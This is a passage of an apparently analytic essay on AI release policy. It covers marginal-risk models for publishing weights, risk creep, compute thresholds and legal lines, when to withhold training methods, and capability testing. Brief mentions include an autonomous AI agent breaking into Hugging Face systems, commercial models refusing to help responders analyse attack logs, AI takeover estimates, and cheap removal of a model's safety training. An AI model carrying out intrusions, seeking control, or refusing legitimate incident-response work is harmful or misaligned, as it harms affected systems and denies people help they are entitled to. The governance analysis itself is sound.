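Suppose H is 10 and G is 4, so θ is 0.6. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 a year, the threshold is 0.525 a year. The developer should publish if it expects adversaries to need less than about 1.9 years on average to find a substitute. If G is negative, because opportunistic misuse outweighs all the benefits, no rate is high enough to justify release. If G is larger than H, release is better even if adversaries would never find a substitute.

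The threshold depends heavily on the discount rate, which Commey kept fixed in the sensitivity tests. At a rate of 0.05 a year, with the same ratio of G to H, the threshold falls to 0.075. Publishing would be better even if adversaries needed 13 years to find a substitute, because the delay would prevent only a small part of a very long run of harm. Someone who expects defences to catch up within a few years has reason to use a higher rate, which makes delay more valuable.

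A fuller version compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Skilled users can remove the default safeguards, but they still deter some casual attackers. Commey calculated which policy did best at 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Open weights with default safeguards did best in 43.6% of the combinations, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

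These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs. With narrower ranges, controlled access won at only 7.7% of the points. With wider ones it won at 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. The shares are more useful for showing which inputs matter than for choosing a policy, since they are not probabilities that a policy is right, and Commey does not present them as such. Controlled access won at 25.3% of the points in the slowest quarter of the range for adversary substitution, but at 12.9% in the fastest. Its share rose from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the highest. A developer that asks only whether a rival state could get a similar model is therefore overlooking opportunistic misusers, who may be the more important group.

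Nobody has measured most of the quantities the model needs, including how long each group takes to find a substitute. Commey warns against using AISI's gap between release dates to estimate that time. A thief may not have to wait for an open model at all, and a small hospital may be unable to run one until long after its release.

### Giving defenders a head start

The defender-first policy gives selected defenders the model before everyone else. Anthropic's Project Glasswing resembles the first stage of this, though Commey's version ends with published weights. Early access protects people only if defenders finish deploying something useful, such as tested software patches, before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the model. If defenders deploy at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the probability that a typical defender succeeds is

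μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that the defender beats the adversary if the window never closes. The second is the chance that one of them finishes before the window closes.

If adversaries take six months on average to find a substitute, their rate is 2 a year. With a deployment rate of 2.5 a year for defenders and a window of half a year, the first factor is 2.5/4.5, or 0.556, and the second is 1 − e^(−2.25), or 0.895. Their product is 0.497, so defenders have about a 50% chance of deploying first. Adversaries have about a 40% chance of finding a substitute first, and there is about a 10% chance that neither has finished when the developer publishes the weights.

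Faster deployment helps defenders more than a longer window does. Doubling the window to a year raises their chance only to 55%, and even an unlimited window would give them less than 56%. If they instead deploy twice as fast during the original six months, their chance rises to 69%. A developer planning such a window should therefore focus on helping defenders write and install patches, and should choose recipients who can do this quickly.

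The formula assumes that adversaries are equally likely to find a substitute at any moment, including the first week. That assumption is reasonable for theft but less so for an open model that another company still has to train. If the substitute arrived after exactly six months, defenders deploying at the same rate would have a 71% chance of finishing first. The defenders' chances therefore depend on the expected source of the substitute as well as the average delay. A new open model would also reach defenders and adversaries on the same day, whereas Commey's calculation assumes that each group finds its substitutes independently.

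### When each release raises the baseline

Many small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each is acceptable on its own. In the example of the twenty groups, publishing the new model added 0.008 attacks a year, which is under the limit of 0.01. That model then becomes the baseline for the next one, which also passes if it adds 0.008. After ten such releases, the developers have added 0.08 attacks a year, eight times the limit, without anyone breaking the rule.

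*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this result when developers measure each model against the most dangerous ones already available. A baseline fixed at an earlier date, such as the tools of 2021 or 2023, would catch the second release in the example because the total would be 0.016. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the gradual increase "risk creep" but cautions that fixed baselines could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with fewer safeguards.

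Companies already make such comparisons when deciding how strictly to protect hosted models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered marginal risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI, for example, could relax its requirements if another developer released a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards, though it said it would stay more protective than that developer.

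Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these comparisons reliably, since they rarely know enough about each other's models and safeguards. Even an accurate comparison can miss an increase in risk, because two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either is alone, and some harms grow with the number of users. One careless release may also lead several companies to relax their rules at once. Williams and colleagues found it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

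The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* objects that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering people's lives. It also argues that developers should be coordinating to avoid unacceptable risks, which becomes harder once each treats the others' behaviour as fixed. The objection is stronger against an industry-wide rule than against a single developer's decision. Once a dangerous model is freely available, withholding a weaker one may prevent very little harm. But if every developer applies this reasoning to slightly stronger models, together they create the situation that each treats as fixed.

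The objection defeats a relative threshold that allows small improvements over the baseline. A stricter rule that lets a developer publish only models weaker than the best open one cannot raise the highest openly available level of capability. But if every developer followed it, that level would never rise, even while open models were harmless. For it to rise, some developer has to release a more capable model than the best open one, and that developer needs an absolute limit to decide when to stop.

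DeepSeek's L1 is close to the stricter rule. L2 and L3 releases raise the baseline, and DeepSeek also requires the red-line analysis for them. According to 智东西, DeepSeek records a model's marginal and cumulative contributions to each risk, so it would have the figures to notice risk creep. To prevent that creep, DeepSeek would have to apply its red lines to the cumulative figure and keep those lines fixed as new models appear.

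In the example, a developer could use a fixed baseline for any model stronger than the best open one and the relative comparison for weaker models. The developer could then publish the first model, which adds 0.008 attacks a year, but not the second, which brings the total to 0.016. If another company later published something stronger, the developer could release its second model, provided it was no cheaper or easier to use. The total risk might still exceed the limit, but this developer would not have caused that.

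### The case for openness at the frontier

A relative threshold tends to keep open models behind closed ones. The guest commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is already an unspoken consensus and a bad one. OpenAI had approved its gpt-oss models partly because they were weaker than the best closed models, and Meta had suggested that it might keep its most capable future models closed. The commentary argues that if advanced AI becomes essential to ordinary work, people will have to rent it from a few companies on terms those companies set.

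The commentary would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when there is strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures could not reduce. Sellers of dangerous materials, security companies and others can also prevent harm, so a developer's control over its model need not be the main protection. If necessary, governments could require outside evaluations and a documented decision before release.

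An incident that Commey describes supports part of this argument. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 of the attacker's recorded actions, commercial models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. They needed an open model, though not necessarily a frontier one, and a provider could also arrange special access for people responding to an attack.

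In August 2025 the commentary held that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim is hard to maintain after the jumps in cyber capability that AISI saw in April 2026, but the commentary's argument about the burden of proof does not depend on it. However, if restrictions must wait for confident evidence of harm, that evidence may arrive after the weights have been released. The commentary's standard of proof is therefore much easier to accept for hosted access than for released weights.

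Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepts that releasing open-weight models could kill many people, but he doubts that campaigning against release is worthwhile at every dangerous level of capability. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), he estimates that releasing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-protected closed models had this ability. Most of these deaths come from an added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. A chance of exactly 0.1% would give only 30,000 expected deaths, so his total requires a chance of about 0.33% or the possibility of much worse pandemics.

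On those figures alone, he thought publication would do more harm than good. But he also put the chance of an AI takeover, in which people lose control of very powerful systems, at roughly 30%. He put expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or 1.6 billion of the world's eight billion people. Open weights could reduce that risk by letting outside researchers study models fully and by making society more aware of what AI can do. Cutting the expected 1.6 billion deaths by one part in 16,000 would offset a year of the deaths he expected from open weights.

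The required reduction is so small that the conclusion depends mainly on whether open weights reduce the takeover risk at all. Greenblatt thought they probably did, but he didn't give much of the argument for this and acknowledged that they could also help outsiders make AI more powerful. One commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could provide most of the research benefit by publishing small models and withholding large ones. Greenblatt also said that better access for researchers at AI companies would substantially weaken his argument.

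He did not endorse publishing these models, and he thought a company that did so on its own authority would be acting aggressively. He advised people mainly worried about takeover not to campaign against such releases, but to press companies to keep their existing promises, test their models properly and remove dangerous virology data.

His view was different for more capable models. He thought open weights would probably be harmful once models could speed up progress in AI methods by about half, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. He was less certain about models that could significantly accelerate research on new biological weapons, but thought publishing those would probably be bad too. He also opposed releases that would reveal important new training methods to competitors who did not already know them, even if the model itself was harmless.

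## Using training compute as the trigger

A developer can apply a capability threshold or a relative threshold only once it has a model to test. It can estimate training compute earlier, because it has to choose the model's size and reserve processors before training starts. If compute were a good enough guide to danger, the developer could decide at that point whether to publish the result.

### Estimating compute in advance

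For the language models behind today's chatbots, a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Nearly all of a model's parameters are weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments that make up the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

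6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, is about this size.

Outsiders can make a similar estimate from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 processor at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 19,000 of them would finish the run above in about ten weeks, though real processors rarely sustain full speed. A company that rents out processors could use this calculation to check a developer's figure without seeing the model's design or training data.

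Compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer could make a model do badly on a particular test without removing the dangerous ability, but training with less compute and the same methods generally produces a weaker model. Because more compute costs more money, a high threshold also exempts most universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that the processing costs about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26.

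### What the legal lines require

Lawmakers have drawn lines at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

| Rule | Line in FLOP | Status | What a developer above the line must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 | While the order stood: notify the government, report how it protected the weights, share the results of safety tests |
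| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks |

None of these rules bars a developer from releasing a model because of how much compute was used to train it. The developer of the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model has duties under the EU Act but not under SB 53, and it may still publish the weights.

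The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold matches the most advanced ones, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the provider can try to show that it poses no systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or expecting to cross it, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The Commission can now also evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU can therefore keep a model off its market, but not on the basis of a FLOP count alone. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company never releases, so withholding a model may not end the developer's duties.

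In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a stronger rule in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold, which he did not specify, for risks from cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block deployment if it found the risk unacceptable. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described Anthropic's ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Compute would still only determine which models were tested, and the decision on release would depend on the results.

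### How a fixed line erodes

Developers keep finding better methods and better training data, so a given ability takes less compute each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate from 2024 that the requirement halves every eight months. Two years contain three such periods, so a developer could then match a 10^26 model with

10^26 / 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP.

After about 27 months it would need less than 10^25, and could reach the same ability without crossing either legal line.

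More recent estimates mostly show a faster fall. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research group Epoch AI in February 2026, gives a best guess of a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of threefold to sixtyfold.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time to halve | Compute that matches a 10^26 model two years later |
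|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 12 months | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 2.8-fold (the 2024 estimate) | 8 months | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 3.6 months | 10^24 |
| 50-fold (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 2.1 months | 4 × 10^22 |
| 60-fold (the highest estimate Barnett cites) | 2 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. The paper tracks over time the least compute any model had used to reach each of several capability levels, and fits a line to each level. A weighted average of the slopes gives sixtyfold progress per year, while the median gives sixteenfold. Over two years, the choice of average changes the estimated progress by a factor of 14.

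I would not lean on any single row, and neither does Epoch AI.

Few developers publish their training compute, some train their models to do well on the tests used for comparison, and existing estimates largely miss gains made after the main training run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge, although both used the same training compute. This comparison suggests a slower pace, and Epoch AI estimates from the GPT models that the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to five each year.

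Some of the gain may be available only to developers with a lot of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most progress is like this, developers with little compute benefit less than the headline rates imply, and a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated more slowly. The evidence is thin, since the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the result depends on extending the trend to 10^23. But even if the compute needed for a given capability only halves each year, it falls to a quarter in two years.

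Barnett concludes that a threshold meant to stop dangerous training must fall as methods improve. When regulators lower a threshold, they burden more developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that even without a lower threshold, 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and Heim and Koessler note that many of them could come from smaller companies and pose little risk. They also see reasons to raise a threshold, such as improved defences. A developer that sets a threshold for its own releases can lower it without burdening anyone else.

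### Abilities that add little to the count

Distillation can produce a capable model with far less compute than the original. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early small language model that kept 97% of the performance of the larger model it was distilled from, with 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, a developer could copy most of the ability of a 10^26 FLOP model using 3 × 10^24 FLOP, though the ratio may not hold for modern models. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that EU regulators can still classify a distilled model as high-impact based on other evidence, such as benchmark scores.

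Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded, has also weakened the link between training compute and capability. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the initial run on a huge body of data, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute. That advice is now outdated. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on further training of a smaller model. Ranking the two by training compute would have put GPT-5, the more capable model, below GPT-4.5.

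Users can also improve results by spending more compute when they run a model, letting it reason for longer or try repeatedly. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 5% of independent attempts. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

An attacker who can recognise a success, such as a break-in that works, gains a great deal from repeated attempts without training the model further. A provider of hosted access can limit the number of attempts, but with open weights the only limit is the attacker's hardware.

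A compute threshold also captures little of the fine-tuning done by outsiders. Under EU guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model, the cutoff would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Yet *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

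### Hooker's criticism and the case for a first filter

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called existing compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker, who then headed a research lab at the AI developer Cohere, objected that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. A developer could also evade the US order's lower threshold for biological models by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

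Much of Hooker's evidence consists of small models that outperform larger ones, as Meta's Llama-3 8B does Falcon 180B. These comparisons somewhat overstate the case against using compute, because they measure size in parameters. Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters as Llama, but Meta trained Llama on more than four times as much text, so by the formula above Falcon used only about five times as much compute. Falcon still performed worse, so the objection holds in a weaker form.

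Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk. But each of these relationships is imprecise, and some abilities seem to appear abruptly as models grow. They therefore want regulators to use compute only as a first filter to decide which models need a closer look, and then use capability tests to determine the safeguards. EU law already takes a similar approach to online platforms. It requires those with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks, without assuming that every large platform is harmful.

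Hooker's own proposal is to rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5–10%. This would give auditors a steady workload, but it can't define a switch point. The rule would select some models even if all were harmless, and it would miss most of the dangerous ones if half were dangerous.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, since neither would let compute alone decide what a developer must do. Hooker's examples are a much stronger argument against treating a low FLOP figure as proof of safety than against treating a high one as a reason to test, because an unnecessary test does far less harm than releasing a dangerous model. A developer can also use a run's planned compute to decide, before training starts, whether to arrange evaluators and secure its servers. Effective compute, which adjusts for better methods, can help the developer decide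 internally when to test again.

For open weights, using training compute even as a first filter saves little testing. Suppose tests show that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP has just reached the developer's capability threshold for withholding weights. Two years later, at the high end of Epoch AI's range, a model could reach the same capability with 4 × 10^22 FLOP. That is enough to train a one-billion-parameter model on 6.7 trillion tokens, and a model that small can run on an ordinary laptop. A cautious developer would therefore have to test almost any general-purpose model it wanted to publish, and any distilled model regardless of its training compute. For hosted access, where the provider can correct a mistake, a compute cutoff of 10^24 FLOP, based on the best guess, is easier to defend.

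Barnett describes a much stronger use of compute, an international agreement that would prohibit training above a set level. Inspectors can look for large clusters of processors before anyone has trained a dangerous model, an advantage that no capability test has. But the agreement would also have to restrict research that makes training more efficient, because each advance lowers the compute needed to build the models it is meant to prevent.

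## Deciding when to stop publishing methods

When a developer publishes a more efficient way to train models, everyone able to use it can build a dangerous model more cheaply. The developer can't decide whether to publish such a method by simply applying its threshold for withholding weights, because a method can't be scored on a hacking test until someone trains a model with it.

A method can also improve many later systems. Bostrom observed that basic AI research yields techniques for a very wide range of tasks, so a developer can seldom publish the harmless uses and withhold the rest. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues give the example of DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. The Chinchilla paper showed how best to divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. They think it may have increased the number of groups able to build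 powerful language models, even though it had nothing to do with weapons or hacking.

Other people may also discover the method for themselves. How much a developer achieves by keeping it secret depends on how long that takes.

### Whether a paper helps attackers or defenders more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether publishing research makes misuse more or less likely. It leaves out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth, so its framework covers only part of the decision.

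Publication helps attackers less if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or heard it from one another, if they don't follow research, or if they lack the money and skill to apply it. It most helps people who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who these people are depends on what the developer discloses. A new idea mostly helps strong groups that had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps weaker groups, since strong ones could write it from the paper, and weights help people who can't afford the training.

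Defenders benefit from publication if they can apply the knowledge and would not have found it themselves. Publication may also draw more people into working on a defence, but this helps only if an effective defence exists and people can adopt it at a reasonable cost. Software flaws usually meet both conditions, because a company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge does even less for defenders, since it helps a country make a bomb but is no use in building shelters.

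Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was often closer to the locks, because misuse can exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases.

That conclusion dates from a debate about fake text and voices. The balance is less clear for cyberattacks, because a method that makes models better at finding software flaws also helps the people who patch them. A method that makes all training cheaper is even harder to classify, because it helps attackers and defenders in every field.

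Shevlane and Dafoe also advised developers to assess the line of research a paper belongs to and the models likely to come out of it. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, critics objected that nobody could steer its text well enough to automate a disinformation campaign, but research soon began to make generated text easier to steer.

Their framework is mainly about deliberate misuse, though they suggest extending it to people who use research negligently. The extension matters for methods because a careless AI company can do harm without intending to. Publishing a method gives it to careless groups as well as careful ones, and Wasil and colleagues point out that even if 90% of the groups building advanced AI are careful, the other 10% may be the most likely to deploy a dangerous system.

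### Possible measures for a method

A developer could measure how much compute a method saves, by training models with and without it and comparing what each needs to reach the same performance. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, a method that saves a factor of four is worth

log 4 / log 10 ≈ 0.6 years

of ordinary progress, or about seven months. If the compute falls only twofold a year, the same method is worth two years.

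Compute savings are easy to compare, but a small experiment can give a misleading figure if the saving changes with scale, as it did for the transformer. Small savings also multiply. Five methods that each save a factor of 1.4 together save a factor of 5.4, yet a rule that allowed publication below 1.5 would allow all five to be published. Compute savings also don't measure what people could build with a method, and some methods matter because they give models a new ability, even if they save no compute.

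The developer could instead consider which dangerous abilities the method makes attainable, and for whom. It would start from its capability threshold for releasing weights and estimate how many other developers could afford to train a model that reached that threshold, with and without the method.

Suppose such a model costs $100 million to train, and four developers can afford it. A new method cuts the cost fourfold to $25 million, which sixteen can afford. Suppose also that each developer with such a model has an independent 2% chance per year of publishing the weights or losing them to a thief. Without the method, the chance that this happens at least once in a year is

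1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 7.8%,

and with it the chance is

1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 27.6%.

Publishing the method therefore adds about 20 percentage points, even if the developer that published it guards its own weights perfectly. The calculation assumes that the twelve newcomers can use the paper immediately. In practice they would also need data and experienced engineers, which would lower the figure, but it would be higher if their security were worse than that of the original four.

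A method that cuts the cost of training to a quarter can matter before anyone has built a dangerous model. Suppose a model at the threshold would cost $400 million, which only one developer could afford, while four could afford $100 million. Publishing the method would raise the number of developers able to build the model from one to four. The developer publishing the paper might have tested all its own models and found them harmless. Those results would justify releasing the models but not the paper, because other developers could use the method to build a more capable model.

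Publishing a method adds risk only until others would have found it anyway. In the first example, suppose the rest of the field would have learned the method within three months. Sixteen developers with the model for three months have a combined risk of 7.8%, the same as four with it for a year, while four with it for three months have a risk of 2.0%. Publishing would then add about 6 percentage points of risk instead of 20. A developer willing to add at most 5 points could publish if it expected the method to become common knowledge within about two and a half months.

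The relevant date is when the method becomes widely known, which may be long after someone else first discovers it. If one of the four rich developers finds the method and keeps it secret, the twelve newcomers still don't have it.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a developer deciding whether to publish should not consider the chance that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" As with relative thresholds, if each developer justifies publishing by pointing to its rivals, together they can cause an outcome that none of them wanted. But a developer would gain almost nothing by waiting if another group's paper on the same method were due next week. A reasonable compromise would be to consider papers that others have published or formally announced, and discoveries that attackers would probably make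 themselves, but not guesses about what rivals may publish.

There is little data for estimating how long others would take to discover an unpublished method. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 in 2019 and published their version, but they worked from OpenAI's description, so their speed doesn't show how long they would have taken to devise the method themselves. Estimating also gets harder as developers publish less, because each knows less about what the others have found. Wasil and colleagues propose storing unpublished findings in private, time-stamped repositories. If several companies did this and an independent body compared the entries, the gaps between matching discoveries would show how long secrets usually last.

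The best basis for a switch point is the ability that a method makes reachable, because this measure is most closely connected to harm. Compute saved could be a first filter for which papers need a full review. The filter should count the combined savings from related papers, and reviewers would also need to look at methods that add new abilities. Wasil and colleagues recommend that a board including safety and security staff do such reviews, using a questionnaire about catastrophic risks.

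### What developers have withheld

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, but that he expected this to change as models became more powerful. OpenAI had written in its charter five years earlier that it expected safety concerns to reduce its publishing. Neither the report nor the charter specified a capability level at which OpenAI would stop disclosing its methods.

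In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. An excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher could not imagine the company now publishing the transformer papers, which Google released in 2017. "Strategic" suggests importance to Google's business, and the reports mention no capability level. A fixed embargo also lasts the same time however dangerous the method is. In the example above, six months' secrecy would delay the twelve newcomers by at most six months, whether the method improved translation or cyberattacks.

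Anthropic stated in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it generally did not publish capabilities research, because it did not want to speed up AI progress, but that it did publish safety research. This policy depends on the type of research, not on how capable models are, so it sets no capability threshold at which publishing stops. It also requires someone to decide which research counts as safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, makes models better behaved and much easier to sell. Anthropic considered it safety research but acknowledged that people dispute this.

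Anthropic has since applied similar reasoning to other people's research about the company. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic had given METR extensive access to internal data and had the right to redact anything that was not already public. It let METR share its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it removed this material because it was confidential and might help competitors move faster.

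Anthropic has a capability threshold for AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in this area. But Anthropic did not give this threshold as its reason for redacting the evidence, and its policy does not tie the threshold to publishing methods. None of the three companies named a capability level at which it would stop publishing its methods.

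### Separating safety from commercial advantage

The immediate effect of withholding a method is that competitors take longer to catch up, whatever the developer's reason. The developer can use its lead to pause for safety work, as in Bostrom's argument, or to win customers. How a company uses its lead is therefore better evidence of its reasons than its own account of them. Anthropic has promised to delay models that pass its AI-research threshold if it has a clear lead, which somewhat supports the safety explanation.

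What a developer withholds can also suggest its motive. DeepMind researchers said the company had held back work showing that Google's own models performed worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Security could be a reason to delay news of a flaw in a rival's model until the rival fixes it. It is hard to think of a security reason for hiding Google's weaker results, so commercial interest seems the better explanation for that decision.

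Anthropic's redactions are more ambiguous. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote to the House of Commons business committee on 4 December 2026 that the redacted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could also accelerate other developers. She declined to give the committee the full report. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

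Byrne's request separates the question of whether rivals should see the evidence from the question of whether anyone outside the company should. The danger of speeding up competitors is a reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a committee that would read it in confidence. The document could still leak, and Anthropic might reasonably want to know how the committee would protect it. But METR's access shows that the company could accept that risk for at least one outside organisation.

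Secrecy also makes outside safety research harder. Researchers who don't know what text a developer used for training can't easily tell whether a model solved a test problem or had already seen the answer. Wasil and colleagues warn that tight restrictions may keep information from people who could find dangerous flaws. White acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI), the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) regretted that Anthropic had removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, though he accepted the redactions if there would have been no report without them. That analysis would help outsiders estimate how much faster AI progress could become, which they need to know when they plan safety work.

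A public threshold could help outsiders tell whether a developer is withholding a method for safety or commercial reasons, provided that an independent reviewer can see the withheld work. Suppose a company announces that it will keep a method secret on safety grounds only if publishing it would allow at least five more developers to build a model past a stated capability threshold. The company may still withhold other methods to protect its business, but it has to label them as commercial secrets. The reviewer could then report each year how many of the withheld papers met the safety criterion, for example eight out of forty. Without the reviewer, the company could describe all forty as dangerous, and outsiders could not check the claim.

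METR's agreement with Anthropic already contains part of this arrangement. It allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR also published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A similar agreement for methods would need a criterion for the reviewer to apply. It should also limit how much detail the reviewer publishes. If the reviewer announced that a company had found a fourfold saving in training costs, its rivals would learn that such a saving exists, whereas an annual count would reveal less.

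The company could still set the threshold so low that almost everything counted as dangerous, but outsiders could at least see and criticise that choice. They could check the company better if it also promised to publish safety research that fell below the threshold, including results that made its own models look bad, and to show the rest to approved researchers in confidence.

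## What capability tests can establish

A developer that has set a capability threshold still has to find out whether a model has reached it. It can't test the feared harm directly, because that would mean helping someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. So it tests something safer and infers the danger from the result.

### From a feared harm to a test score

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company withheld from general release, describes a test in which biologists used the model to write a laboratory procedure for producing a known virus.

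| Step | What Anthropic did | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Imagined people with basic technical training making and releasing a known biological weapon | Attackers may choose another route |
| Required skills | Identified the ability to work out a complete laboratory procedure, among others | The list may leave out a skill, or include one that attackers can do without |
| Proxy task | Gave PhD-level biologists up to 16 hours to write such a procedure | Writing a procedure is easier than carrying it out |
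| Elicitation | Gave them a version of the model without its safeguards, plus search and research tools | Attackers may find ways to get more out of the model |
| Score | Counted critical errors, out of 18 possible | Only 12 people used the model, so chance matters |
| Judgement | Treated an average below 1.8 errors as notable | The cutoff is itself an estimate |

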